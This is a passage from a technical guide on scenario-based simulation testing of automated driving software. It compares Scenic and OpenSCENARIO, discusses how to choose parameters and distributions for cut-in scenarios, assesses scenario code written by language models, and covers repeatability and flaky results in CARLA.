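        <Range lowerLimit="10" upperLimit="50"/>
      </DistributionRange>
    </DeterministicSingleParameterDistribution>
  </Deterministic>
</ParameterValueDistribution>
```

A tool that supports these files replaces the default each time it loads the scenario, here with 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres. If the tester adds ranges for other parameters, the tool runs every combination. Six Ego speeds and five closing speeds would make 5 × 6 × 5 = 150 runs. The tester can also list complete sets of values, which is useful for combinations measured in real traffic.

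For random variation, the tester specifies the number of runs, a random seed and a distribution for each parameter. ASAM's *9.3 Parameter value distribution file* lists uniform, normal, log-normal and Poisson distributions, histograms and weighted lists of values. Each describes a single parameter, so they can't represent a correlation such as faster cars leaving longer gaps. The tester can still link values with a simple formula in the scenario file, for example by varying the difference in speed, as in the Scenic program, and calculating the other car's speed as `${$v - $closing}`.

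### The cut-in in OpenSCENARIO DSL

The DSL has a Python-like syntax. The following version of the cut-in uses constructs from version 2.1, with the same illustrative values as the Scenic program, converted to kilometres per hour:

```
import osc.standard

scenario cut_in:
    ego: vehicle
    other: vehicle
    road: route with:
        keep(it.min_lanes == 2)
    v: speed
    gap: length
    keep(v in [36kph..72kph])
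    keep(gap in [10m..50m])

    do serial:
        approach: parallel:
            ego.drive() with:
                along(route: road)
                speed(v, at: start)
            other.drive() with:
                along(route: road)
                lane(left_of: ego, at: start)
                position([60m..80m], ahead_of: ego, at: start)
                speed([7kph..22kph], slower_than: ego, at: start)
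                position(gap, ahead_of: ego, at: end)
        change_lane: parallel(duration: [2s..5s]):
            ego.drive()
            other.drive() with:
                lane(same_as: ego, at: end)
```

`ego` and `other` are actors, and `drive()` is an action. The lines after `with:` are modifiers, which restrict the action. The program requires the other car to be 60 to 80 metres ahead when the approach starts and exactly `gap` metres ahead when it ends. It doesn't specify how the car gets from the first position to the second. `serial` runs the two phases one after the other, and `parallel` makes both cars drive during each phase. A third operator, `one_of`, provides alternatives, such as the other car either changing lane or braking in its own lane. The `cover` directive records which parameter values the runs have used.

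`keep` states a constraint. The first one requires a road with two lanes, and the tool searches whatever map it has for a suitable stretch. Another author can import the scenario and add `keep(gap < 20m)` without editing the original, and the tool must satisfy both constraints. This makes large libraries practical, but new constraints can contradict old ones. Foretellix, whose commercial tools run the DSL, therefore distinguishes three kinds of constraint. The tool must satisfy hard constraints, an author can override default constraints with an explicit value, and the tool may ignore soft constraints in a conflict.

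Scenic's `Range(10, 20)` defines a uniform distribution, whereas the DSL's similar-looking `keep(v in [36kph..72kph])` only specifies which values are permitted. A tool that chose 36 km/h every time would comply with it. According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), the DSL's current version, 2.2.0, has no built-in distribution function, so a tester who wants a distribution has to call an external method. Without such a method, the share of runs that end in a crash depends partly on how the tool's solver picks values, so it shouldn't be read as a crash rate.

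### What must happen, and how

A DSL program describes what should happen without specifying how. In an example from ASAM's *7.1 Introduction*, a vehicle goes from 30 to 90 km/h, and any way of gaining speed fits the description. Formally, the program defines a set of acceptable traces, which are records of all participants' movements over time. A tool can therefore use the same program to produce a run or to check whether a recorded run is an instance of the scenario.

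It is easier to check whether a run matches a scenario than to generate a run that does. The standard defines which traces match, but according to ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, it doesn't define how to choose the next step of a run. In the cut-in, the tool has to find a speed for the other car that brings the gap to, say, 30 metres at the end of the approach. This is harder because the system under test controls the Ego. If the Ego slows down early, a plan based on constant speed fails, and the tool has to adjust the other car during the run. For some actions, the standard lets a tool violate the limits on a vehicle's movement to hit the exact values, although a cut-in where the other car jumps sideways would reveal little about the Ego's braking. For other actions, the standard gives priority to physics.

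### Compiling to CARLA behaviour trees

Two projects from 2026 address the problem with open tools. In one, Gamage and Gamage built a compiler that turns DSL programs into behaviour trees for CARLA. The leaves of a behaviour tree are actions and conditions, and the nodes above them determine whether the branches below run in sequence or in parallel. The simulator goes through the tree at every time step.

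The compiler parses the program and goes through the result twice, first to collect the names and then to link each one to its definition. It places the vehicles according to the modifiers marked `at: start`. It turns `serial` and `parallel` into the corresponding nodes of the tree, `drive()` into a routine that follows points along the road, and a speed modifier into the target of a feedback controller. Because the tree evaluates distances and speeds at each step, the other cars can respond to what the Ego does.

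Gamage and Gamage demonstrate the compiler with a lorry that overtakes the Ego, cuts in when it is 10 metres ahead and slows to 10 km/h below the Ego's cruising speed. The Ego swerves into the next lane and flashes its headlights, and both vehicles then stop in front of an obstacle. The program also scripts the Ego's actions, so the demonstration tests the compiler, not driving software. The demonstration includes no measurements of speed or reliability, and they expect the Python code to run more slowly in dense traffic.

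The compiler needs no external solver, mainly because the scenario writer does the planning. In the demonstration, the lorry drives at a set speed until it is far enough ahead, and an explicit command then moves it one lane to the left. This is close to the trigger-and-action style of XML, but in a more convenient notation. Gamage and Gamage estimate that a typical scenario takes 20 to 50 lines in the DSL and 150 to 300 in XML, but their own DSL example runs to 129 lines, including comments and blank lines.

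### Planning with RoadLogic

RoadLogic, the system that Bartocci and colleagues built, searches for a way to satisfy the description. It works in four steps:

1. It translates the program into an automaton, a diagram of phases in which each arrow carries the condition for moving on, such as "the other car is 1 to 10 metres ahead".
2. It turns the automaton into a problem in answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver looks for a set of facts that satisfies all the rules. The road becomes a grid of cells one metre long and one lane wide, and time advances in fixed steps, for example of one second. The solver lengthens the plan step by step until it meets every condition in order.
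3. A motion planner called FrenetiX takes the plan's positions as waypoints and drives the cars through them in the CommonRoad simulator, with realistic steering and acceleration.
4. A monitor compares the recorded run with the automaton. If the run doesn't match, RoadLogic rejects it and makes a new plan.

Bartocci and colleagues tested this on seven scenarios: following a car, changing lane, avoiding a parked vehicle, and four kinds of overtaking. They first let the solver set all the details and generated ten runs of each scenario, usually within minutes. All 70 runs conformed to the specification, but those of any one scenario were nearly alike, because the solver tends to make a new plan by altering the last step of the previous one. The team then set the starting distances and other parameters at random and generated 50 runs of each scenario. These varied much more, but some violated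 the specification and others timed out, especially in the version of overtaking that fixes the slower car's lane.

Even the greater variety is hard to judge, because the team measured the similarity of two runs by the share of grid cells that vehicles occupied in both, regardless of when. Two cut-ins along the same path would count as identical even if one was gentle and the other was followed by hard braking.

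For testing, RoadLogic has two larger limitations. First, FrenetiX drove all the vehicles towards waypoints from a common plan, which a real system under test would not follow. The success rates therefore show that RoadLogic can stage a scenario with cooperative drivers. Second, the solver's general rules forbid collisions and very small gaps between vehicles. These rules keep the traffic plausible but exclude some of the most dangerous cut-ins, even if the scenario's `keep` lines allow them. Bartocci and colleagues raise the wider question of which rules belong in the scenario, where everyone can see them, and which belong in the tool.

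One run matched the overtaking program without being an overtake. The faster car started behind the slower one in the middle lane, moved left and pulled ahead. The slower car then moved left too and ended up behind it. The run met every condition in the program because none of them required the slower car to stay in its lane.

The cut-in program above has the same flaw. Its last line requires both cars to be in the same lane at the end, which is also true if the Ego changes lanes to the left and ends up behind the other car. Replacing that line with `change_lane(num_of_lanes: 1, side: right)`, which applies only to the other car, is better than requiring the Ego to keep its lane, because that requirement would stop runs in which the system under test swerves to avoid a crash from counting as cut-ins.

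The two projects also interpret `one_of` differently. In RoadLogic, a run conforms if it matches at least one of the alternatives. In the CARLA compiler, all the branches start together and the block ends when one of them succeeds. Gamage and Gamage use this to write "drive until the gap is small enough", with driving as one branch and waiting for the gap as the other. Under RoadLogic's reading, the same lines would also accept a run in which the car drives on and the gap never gets small enough. A scenario in standard syntax is therefore not yet portable, and a tester should rerun a few known cases after changing tools.

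### Choosing a language

| | Scenic 3 | OpenSCENARIO XML | OpenSCENARIO DSL | GeoScenario2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Part of the language | Separate file, one parameter at a time | External methods | Named distributions, defined elsewhere |
| Constraints | Hard, soft and over time | Mostly through triggers | `keep` and modifiers | Ranges and lists of values |
| Exchange between tools | Needs Scenic itself | Best of the four | Standard syntax, few tools | Needs its own server |
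| Simulator support | Several, including CARLA | Wide, often for older versions | Commercial tools and new open ones | Own server, experimental link to CARLA |
| Readability | Short, Python-like | Long, but editors can help | Usually short, Python-like | XML with a map editor |

Scenic is the best choice for a tester who wants to know how often something happens under a stated distribution, or which feature a system responds to, because both tasks require control over how the parameters vary together. *VAST* also cites readability as a reason to use Scenic, though this is a stronger reason to choose it over OpenSCENARIO XML than over OpenSCENARIO DSL. However, Scenic requires integration work. For *VAST*, this meant writing a new interpreter and a map converter, because Autoware's scenario tool accepted only OpenSCENARIO 1.2 and its maps were in a format that Scenic couldn't read.

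XML has the strongest case for exchanging fixed tests. BMW's *OSC ALKS scenarios* provides 15 tests derived from the UN regulation on automated lane-keeping as XML files for any compliant simulator. However, some tools support the standard only partly. MathWorks documents export from its scenario editor to versions 1.0 and 1.1, but the current version is 1.4.0. According to CARLA's *OpenSCENARIO Support*, ScenarioRunner ignores the vehicle dimensions in the file and uses those of its own car models. As a result, the same bumper-to-bumper gap can put the cars' centres a different distance apart than in another simulator. ASAM cautions that results may not match between simulators.

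The DSL suits an organisation that maintains hundreds of scenarios and wants to reuse them on many maps, provided it has a tool that can run them, which at present probably means a commercial one. The organisation can still work with partners who use XML, because a tool can export each concrete scenario as an XML file. ASAM gives this conversion as one reason for keeping the standards aligned.

Four smaller languages have narrower uses. WISE Lab's GeoScenario2 combines its XML format with models of human drivers and pedestrians, which helps when other road users need to react realistically. OpenSCENARIO DSL adopted many ideas from M-SDL, so M-SDL now matters mainly to teams with existing M-SDL libraries. Paracosm, a research language from 2019, treats test environments as programs with parameters and may interest teams that want to cover combinations of those parameters systematically. WMG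 SDL, from the University of Warwick, has one level close to structured English and a more detailed one for simulation, so regulators and engineers can work from related descriptions of the same scenario.

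## Choosing the parameters, their ranges and their distributions

The cut-in programs in Scenic and OpenSCENARIO vary the cars' speeds and the gap between them. None of them sets the other car's indicator, so running them repeatedly won't show whether the driving software relies on it. A feature that the tester leaves out usually takes the simulator's default value and tends to keep it in every run. Later steps can't correct the omission, because coverage measures only count combinations of the parameters in the program, and a search for failures only tries other values for those parameters.

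### How few numbers can describe a cut-in

For a given starting gap, UN Regulation 157 describes a cut-in by three parameters, which are the Ego's speed, the other car's speed and the other car's sideways speed. It doesn't explain why it uses these three. De Gelder and Op den Camp, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, note that many studies also choose their parameters without explaining why, and they set out to measure how much the choice matters.

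Describing a cut-in with parameters, a short list of numbers, lets a tester create cut-ins that nobody recorded and state the range that a system must handle. The tester can also estimate how common each combination of values is, which any estimate of risk requires, and concentrate the simulations on dangerous values. A simulator can instead take the other car's path straight from a recording, but a recording is only one case.

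The drawback is that different manoeuvres can have the same parameter values. Take the earlier example, in which the Ego drives at 100 km/h, the other car cuts in 20 metres ahead at 80 km/h, and the gap closes in 3.6 seconds if neither changes speed. If the other car brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the gap closes in 2.9 seconds. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², the gap never falls below 4.6 metres, even if the Ego does nothing. The starting speeds are the same in all three cases, so a test built on them can't distinguish a likely crash from a fairly harmless manoeuvre.

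To find out how often such losses change a test result, de Gelder and Op den Camp simulated the 362 cut-ins from German motorways with the other car following either its recorded path or a path rebuilt from a few parameters. They ran every cut-in at ten starting time gaps, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, which gave 3,620 cases. They used four models of a careful human driver, one at a time, to control the Ego. A run failed if it led to a collision, came within one second of a collision at the cars' current speeds, or required very hard braking.

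The comparison treats the recorded version as correct. Recall is the share of its failures that also occur in the simplified version, and precision is the share of the simplified version's failures that also occur in the recorded one. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the recorded version fails in 100 runs, the simplified version in 150, and both in 90, recall is 90%, precision is 60% and F1 is 0.72.

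Seven simplified versions of the cut-in were tested this way. Adding the other car's average acceleration to the three speeds improved the scores. Dropping the sideways speed generally made the scores much worse. The other car then jumped into the Ego's lane instantly, so the Ego had less time to react and failed runs it would otherwise have passed. The best results generally came from four or five numbers that a statistical method extracted from the recordings.

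One driver model was an exception. It brakes only when the time to collision drops below a threshold, which makes it very sensitive to changes in the other car's speed. For two of the three failure criteria, the versions that included acceleration scored best with this model, even the one with the instant lane change. So the right parameters depend on both the driver and the manoeuvre. When the car ahead simply braked, the regulation's parameters mostly erred in the more dangerous direction and missed failures that occurred with the recorded path.

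De Gelder and Op den Camp recommend that the regulation require the parameters to be justified for the particular system, type of scenario and pass criterion. They also suggest running some recorded scenarios alongside the simplified ones to check that the simplification still holds. They don't recommend always taking the version with the highest F1 score, because a simpler one is easier to cover and to do statistics with.

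This seems right as far as it goes, but the check cannot show whether an indicator light matters, because the recordings contain only the paths of vehicles and the four driver models respond only to positions and movements. A tester of camera-based driving software who relied on this check alone would conclude without evidence that the indicator doesn't matter.

### What happens with too many

Using more parameters preserves more information about each scenario, but the data soon become too sparse to cover their combinations. Dividing each parameter's range into ten bands gives 1,000 combinations for three parameters and 100,000 for five. An earlier study, *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Hof and colleagues, 2022), had 289 cut-ins from 63 hours of driving by 20 people on a set route. Even with three parameters,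 at least 711 of the 1,000 combinations would contain no cut-ins. Nobody could tell from the data whether an empty combination is impossible, rare, or just absent from those 63 hours.

Their solution was to start with far too many numbers and let the data show which ones could go. They described each cut-in by the other car's speed and sideways position at 50 moments, plus the duration, the Ego's starting speed and the starting distance, which makes 103 numbers. They then applied singular value decomposition, a standard technique that finds the patterns in which the recordings differ most from one another. Each cut-in becomes approximately

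average cut-in + *a*₁ × pattern 1 + *a*₂ × pattern 2 + *a*₃ × pattern 3.

The patterns are the same for every cut-in, so just three numbers, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, describe a particular one. To generate a new cut-in, the program picks a recorded one at random, adds random noise to its three numbers and converts the result back into a path. This keeps the links between speed, distance and duration roughly as they were in traffic, without assuming that any of them follows a bell curve.

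To decide how many patterns to keep, de Gelder and colleagues held back a fifth of the recordings and measured how far the generated cut-ins were from them. Write *D*new for that distance and *D*old for the distance to the recordings that the method had used. The score, where lower is better, is

*D*new + 0.25 × (*D*new − *D*old).

The second term penalises a method that copies its input. For cut-ins, three patterns gave the best score, 1.30. A conventional description with five physical parameters, including a constant speed for the other car, scored about 1.7.

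Three patterns account for 84.5% of the variation between the recorded cut-ins, and a fourth would raise this to 94.1%. The method tends to smooth out short-lived changes. A driver who hesitates halfway across the line would probably appear to change lane slowly and steadily, although the hesitation may be what confuses the driving software. With 231 recordings to learn from, three patterns gave the most realistic set of cut-ins overall. When de Gelder and Op den Camp later compared pass and fail results on the motorway data, four or five patterns generally did better than three. These findings are compatible because a set that is realistic overall can still get individual crashes wrong.

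The extracted numbers also have no physical meaning, which is a serious drawback for anyone trying to find out what a system responds to. For the scenarios in which the car ahead brakes, raising the first number by one unit shortens the manoeuvre by 1.5 seconds, lowers the starting speed by 15 km/h and adds 0.28 seconds to the time gap. If failures become more common as that number rises, the tester doesn't know which of these changes is responsible. Ordinary parameters such as speed and gap are better for that purpose, even if the resulting traffic is a little less lifelike.

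### Where scenarios and ranges come from

Recorded traffic is the only common source that can supply ranges, links between parameters and frequencies together. But the frequencies are those of the place where the traffic was recorded, and dangerous cases are scarce. De Gelder and colleagues warn that if a data set contains no reckless cut-ins, their method will generate hardly any, even if the tester favours dangerous values. The other car's path is also fixed in advance, whereas a real driver might abandon the lane change on seeing that the Ego isn't slowing down. For such cases they propose replacing the path with a model of the driver and varying the model's settings.

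The pre-crash typology of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sorts crashes by what the vehicles were doing just beforehand. A tester can use it to decide which types of scenario to write, including cut-ins. It doesn't give the gap in metres for a cut-in, though, and because it is based on crashes involving human drivers, it may leave out mistakes that only software makes.

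Reports of individual collisions go into more detail, and those that California's Department of Motor Vehicles collects all involve automated vehicles. In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn 33 of these reports into OpenSCENARIO files. Their program then altered the road users' behaviour, paths and physical properties, as well as the weather, until it had 4,373 files of 1,519 types. The driving software Autoware showed 1,788 unexpected behaviours in these scenarios, including clumsy or jerky driving as well as unsafe driving.

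The 33 reports yielded an average of 46 types of scenario each, so most of the variety came from the alterations that Ji and colleagues had decided to make. Their program also puts vehicles in the leftmost available lane unless the manoeuvre requires another one, which is another case of a default replacing a parameter. Because every report describes a collision, the reports cannot be used to estimate how often the same situation ends without one.

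Lists drawn up by experts have the advantage that anyone can read them and notice what is missing. In *Text2Scenario*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025) compiled such a list, partly from NHTSA's pre-crash documents, with six groups of components: road layout, traffic facilities, temporary changes such as cones, other road users, weather and time of day, and the Ego. A language model reads the tester's description and picks the closest components, and a program assembles them into a scenario file. The team made 368 scenarios this way and found 533 safety violations in the driving systems they tested. A scenario can contain only what is on the list. The examples that Cai and colleagues give for other road users include yielding, braking and changing lane, but not indicating.

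For the cut-in, a reasonable approach is to take the type of scenario from a typology, the ranges from recorded traffic, and the extra features from someone who knows what the software's sensors can detect. The extra features are the easiest to skip, because nothing in a data set shows that they are needed.

### Scenario code written by language models

A language model can also write the whole scenario program from a description. This saves work, but the program may not run, and even if it does, the simulation may not show what the tester asked for. Published success rates often measure only whether the program runs.

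The early attempts failed mostly because the models wrote invalid code. Scenic is a rare language, so they had seen little of it in training. In *ScenicNL*, Elmaaroufi, Shanker and colleagues (2024) first simply asked the models of the time for a Scenic program, and 1% of the results were syntactically correct. Giving the models a few examples raised this to 11%. The team then built a longer process to turn California collision reports into programs. The model first simulates a discussion among three experts about which objects matter, what the report leaves out and what values the missing details might have. For a collision between a car and a cyclist, one expert listed the car's rear fender as a separate object, and the panel removed it. The model then writes the program in parts, with three similar programs as examples for the final step. A compiler checks the unfinished code and returns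 any errors for correction.

The process took nearly two minutes per program, and 90% of the resulting programs were syntactically correct. Human raters gave the programs 4.1 out of 5 for accuracy, but they saw only those for the easy reports. CARLA had no suitable map for most of the reports of medium difficulty.

*David vs. Goliath* tested 13 language models of different sizes on 30 test descriptions, and 11 researchers from the automotive field rated the simulations from five of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest of the models, with 52.8 out of 100, while the reference programs scored 93.8. Descriptions for which a model produced no simulation appear to have counted as zero. GPT-4o produced about 20 simulations, so those would have averaged around 79. Qwen2.5Coder, an open model with 14 billion weights that is small enough to run on the team's own computer, reached 88% of GPT-4o's score.

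Whether a program compiles and whether its simulation matches the description need to be measured separately. Programs from the version of Qwen2.5Coder with only 1.5 billion weights compiled for 90% of the descriptions, slightly more than GPT-4o's 87%, but the simulations often left out important elements or added unrequested ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the opposite problem. It produced only 11 simulations, mostly of easy and static scenes, but they were good. *David vs. Goliath* points out that a Scenic file containing only comments also counts as syntactically correct.

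*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, July 2026) reports results on a harder set of 123 descriptions, taken from CARLA's public driving challenge, NHTSA's crash and pre-crash data and three UN regulations. The system splits a description into the road, the Ego, each other object and the restrictions. It writes the code for these one after another, each time looking up similar code and taking account of what it has already written. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 94 of the 123 programs (76%) ran in the simulator. For two older systems using the same model, the figures were 30% and 16%.

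For the programs that ran, a human evaluator compared the simulation with the description, layer by layer. The average match was 76%, and multiplying this by the share of programs that ran gives an overall accuracy of 58%. The match ranged from 96% for weather and time of day to 58% for objects, including moving ones, with the road at 91%. Moving objects matter most in a cut-in test, and counting only the object layer lowers the overall accuracy to about 44%.

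| | Code is valid | Program runs in simulator | Match with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elmaaroufi and colleagues | 90% | – | 4.1 out of 5, easy reports only |
| *David vs. Goliath*, GPT-4o | 87% | 70% | 52.8 out of 100 |
| Gao and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash | – | 76% | 76% of the content, where the program ran |

The rows are not directly comparable because their descriptions and scoring methods differ. Researchers working on OpenSCENARIO have met similar difficulties. Gu, Seceleanu and colleagues found the direct output of language models inadequate and put a structured compiler between the model and the simulation files. *SAFE Harnessing LLM for Scenario Driven ADS Testing from Multimodal Crash Data* (2026) reports that models reading crash reports often invent details and lose the structure of the map.

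Newer models will probably write valid code more often, and they may also get the moving objects right. But no model can recover facts that a report doesn't contain, and each system fills in the missing details in its own way. If a description doesn't clearly specify the map, the weather or the car, the system by Gao and colleagues uses one particular town, a clear noon and a Lincoln saloon. A tester who generates 100 scenarios from descriptions that don't mention the weather may therefore test only one kind of weather.

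The system by Elmaaroufi and colleagues makes up a distribution. For the cyclist in the collision report, the model generated a normal distribution with a mean speed of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. Scenic measures speed in metres per second, so this cyclist nearly always rides at between 29 and 43 km/h. That is fast for a city street, and a cyclist at an ordinary 18 km/h will practically never appear. The line of code looks the same as one based on measurements, so anyone who uses such a program should check every number that the report didn't supply.

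### Natural, uniform and weighted distributions

Once the parameters and their ranges are settled, the tester has to decide how often each value should come up. Three kinds of distribution are in use, and the same software can look nearly perfect or dreadful depending on the choice. Suppose some driving software crashes whenever a car cuts in less than 15 metres ahead, and never otherwise. With invented figures for how common short gaps are, 1,000 runs would be expected to produce the following:

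| Distribution of the gap | Share of gaps below 15 m | Crashes in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural, as measured on the road | 0.1% | 1 |
| Uniform from 10 to 50 m | 12.5% | 125 |
| Weighted to short gaps | 50% | 500 |

Sampling at **natural frequency** estimates how often the software will crash in the traffic that the data represent. It requires good recordings and is inefficient because most runs are easy. In the example, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 runs produce no crash, which would leave the tester with no sign of the fault.

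A **uniform distribution** shows where in the range the software fails. All 125 crashes happened at gaps below 15 metres, which makes the limit clear. Drawing each parameter independently also helps to separate their effects, unless a constraint links them, as the two-second rule did. The percentage of crashes has no meaning outside the test because it depends on where the tester ended the range. Extending the range of gaps to 90 metres would halve the percentage without any change in the software. De Gelder and Op den Camp spaced their time gaps evenly, and one of their driver models collided in 349 of the 3,620 runs with recorded paths. The resulting 9.6% is useful for comparing driver models or parameter sets, but it isn't a crash rate for motorways.

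Testers use a distribution **weighted to hard cases** to find failures quickly and collect enough of them to study. The crash percentage then mainly reflects how strongly the tester favoured short gaps. If the tester knows how common each case is on the road, they can reweight the results to estimate the natural crash rate. De Gelder and colleagues designed their estimate of natural frequencies partly for this purpose. Without such an estimate, the tester can learn under what conditions the software crashes, but not how often it will crash on the road.

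A test programme can use separate batches of runs for these purposes, provided that nobody pools them afterwards and reports a single percentage.

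## Running a scenario in CARLA and scoring the result

A test's crash percentage depends on how the tester sampled the scenarios. It can also depend on chance in the simulator, because the same concrete scenario may end in a crash in one run but not in the next. CARLA runs on a game engine, and game engine developers prioritize smooth graphics over identical reruns. A tester therefore has to remove as much of this variation as possible, and measure the rest, before relying heavily on a score.

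### Making a run repeatable

By default, CARLA runs in asynchronous mode, in which the server advances the simulation as fast as it can without waiting for the client. If the computer is busy and the driving software takes longer to process an image, the simulated cars will have moved further by the time the brake command arrives. In synchronous mode, according to CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, the server waits before each step for a "tick", a message from the client that it is ready to go on. The test script should send the tick only after the driving software has returned its command.

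The time step has to be fixed as well. With a variable step, the amount of simulated time in each step depends on how long the computer took over the previous one, so a fast and a slow computer calculate slightly different movements. These lines deal with both problems and set the random seeds:

```
random.seed(7)                        # choices made by the test script
settings = world.get_settings()
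settings.synchronous_mode = True      # server waits for the script
settings.fixed_delta_seconds = 0.05   # 20 steps per simulated second
world.apply_settings(settings)
tm = client.get_trafficmanager()
tm.set_synchronous_mode(True)
tm.set_random_device_seed(7)          # choices made by background traffic
```

CARLA's traffic manager drives the background cars. Release 0.9.11 introduced a deterministic mode for the traffic manager, which works only if both it and the world are synchronous (CARLA, 2020). A step of 0.05 seconds is coarse for the movement of a car's suspension, but CARLA can split each step into smaller ones for the physics. In CARLA's own example, the car's vertical acceleration settles on a consistent value only when these smaller steps last 0.01 seconds or less.

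Scenic has its own seed, which the tester sets on the command line, for example with `--seed 7`. A seed makes a random number generator produce the same sequence every time, but a run is repeatable only if the program also requests the numbers in the same order. If a behaviour draws a new braking strength whenever the Ego comes close, a cautious Ego causes fewer draws, and every later draw gets a different value. Two driving systems tested with the same seed then meet different traffic. Testers can avoid this by drawing all the random values in the main program before the run starts.

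A drawback of synchronous mode is that the simulation pauses while the driving software computes, so even slow software responds without delay in simulated time. On a real road, a car at 100 km/h travels 8.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. If the software needs about 0.3 seconds in the car, the tester can hold back each command by six simulation steps of 0.05 seconds to reproduce the delay and keep it the same in every run.

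Even with these settings, the script should check what CARLA has placed in the scene. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) points out that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested vehicles and pedestrians it placed. A few lines of code can count them at the first step and save their positions, which shows whether two runs started from the same scene.

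### How much variation remains

In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) repeated the same CARLA scenarios with cars and pedestrians and compared the recorded positions. Under some conditions, the deviation from the average path reached 59 centimetres, which matters in a lane where a car has 85 centimetres to spare on each side. They consider 1 centimetre acceptable for city driving, and CARLA stayed within that limit only when the load on the computer was 75% or less and the run ended at the first collision. Running many simulations at once on one machine to save time may therefore make them less repeatable.

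Chance and colleagues argue that rounding errors, though often blamed, can't alone make two runs differ, because the same calculations in the same order produce the same errors. But the order can change when a computer spreads the work over several processor cores or a graphics card, which changes the rounding.

In the more recent *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how often such differences change a test result. They ran each of 220 short CARLA routes ten times with TransFuser++, a neural-network driving system. Each route contains one dangerous event. On 96 routes (44%), the number of rule violations differed between runs.

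One of the least repeatable routes was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway, which had six different outcomes in ten runs. In one run, the other car accelerated past the Ego before cutting in, and they collided severely enough to end the drive. In another, the other car moved over while it was still behind the Ego. That collision was milder, and the Ego recovered and finished the route.

The 44% includes scenarios with one violation in the first run and two in the second, so it is not the share of tests that flip between pass and fail. Results for most requirements varied little. The two that varied most were avoiding collisions with vehicles and keeping up with traffic, and CARLA 0.9.15, the version in the study, has a known fault in its collision detection that may explain part of the variation. On 217 of the 220 routes, the runs diverged within the first three sets of sensor readings, so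 most of the variation seems to begin when CARLA sets up the scene.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) measured how often test results changed between pass and fail. They tested up to four requirements in each of five set-ups, and the table gives their figure for the requirement whose result changed most often. BeamNG and MetaDrive are two other driving simulators.

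| Study | Simulator and driving system | Tests, ten runs each | Result changed between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in driver | 1,000 | 16% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver, with traffic | 1,000 | 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver, empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
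| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in neural network | 1,000 | 0.3% |

The two BeamNG rows use the same simulator and driver. The tests on the empty road change only the shape of the road, and almost all of the variation in results disappears. Small differences probably grow when several vehicles respond to one another, which would be a problem for cut-in tests.

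Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 tests that gave different results when repeated. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street that vanished from under the car. In the others, the Ego lost stability or drove a little differently, for example hitting a vehicle in some runs and missing it in others. These cases are worth keeping because a system that avoids a crash by only a few centimetres, and by luck, has a real weakness.

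### How many repeats

If a scenario ends in a crash in one run out of five, the chance of seeing at least one crash is 20% with a single run, 49% with three runs and 89% with ten. Even ten passes in a row are compatible with a crash probability of up to 26% at 95% confidence. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios with ten runs each before the main experiment, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes a run.

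Repeating tests is a poor way to find more failures. With Pylot, Amini and colleagues found 19 tests that broke the safe-distance requirement when they ran each test once, and 66 when they ran each one ten times and kept the worst result. But the repeats took ten times as many simulations, and that many single runs of new tests would have found about 190 failing tests if they had failed at the same rate. A tester estimating a crash rate over many scenarios should mostly run new ones.

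A tester needs to repeat a test to learn whether a particular failure will recur, or whether a new version of the software handles a particular scenario better than the old one. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that predict from a single run whether a test is likely to vary between runs, so that the tester can repeat only the tests they flag. The classifiers had F1 scores between 0.82 and 0.96 in three set-ups.

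Another check is to run the scenario in a second simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds on the idea that a result is less likely to be a fluke if both simulators produce it. Running a complete driving system in a second simulator takes a lot of work, though, because each simulator has its own sensor models and data formats.

### Scripted, triggered and reactive road users

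A perfectly repeatable scenario can still fail to put the Ego in the intended situation. Suppose the other car starts 75 metres ahead at 80 km/h and a script makes it change lanes after exactly ten seconds. An Ego at 100 km/h is then about 19 metres behind it, which is a demanding cut-in. An Ego whose software prefers 90 km/h is still 47 metres behind, so it passes even though the cut-in has hardly tested it.

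A **trigger** solves part of the problem. If the other car changes lanes when the gap falls to 20 metres, both systems face the same gap, although the slower one reaches it about ten seconds later and further down the road. The danger still differs, because the slower Ego would need 7.2 seconds to close the gap and the faster one only 3.6. A trigger based on the time to collision would equalise those times, but the gaps would then differ. Neither trigger fires if the Ego slows to 80 km/h behind the other car.

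**Reactive** road users follow a driver model, so they brake, make room or give up a lane change depending on what the Ego does. This is more realistic, particularly for the cars behind the Ego, which would otherwise run into it whenever it braked. But their reactions can also hide aggressive driving by the Ego. If the Ego accelerates to close the gap and the other driver backs off, the run ends without an incident and the Ego's software looks safe.

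A triggered car is usually the better choice for comparing how two versions of driving software handle the cut-in. Reactive traffic is better for estimating what would happen on a real road, if the driver models are realistic. With either, the script should record the gap and both speeds when the lane change starts. It should also give runs without a cut-in a separate result, such as "not exercised", so that nobody counts them as passes.

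### Turning a run into a number

A pass or fail result doesn't show how narrowly the run passed or failed. To measure this, testers usually write the requirement as a formula in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, and calculate its robustness value. The value is positive if the run satisfied the requirement and negative if the run violated it, and its size shows by how much.

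For the requirement "the distance *d* to the other car is always above 5 metres", the robustness value is

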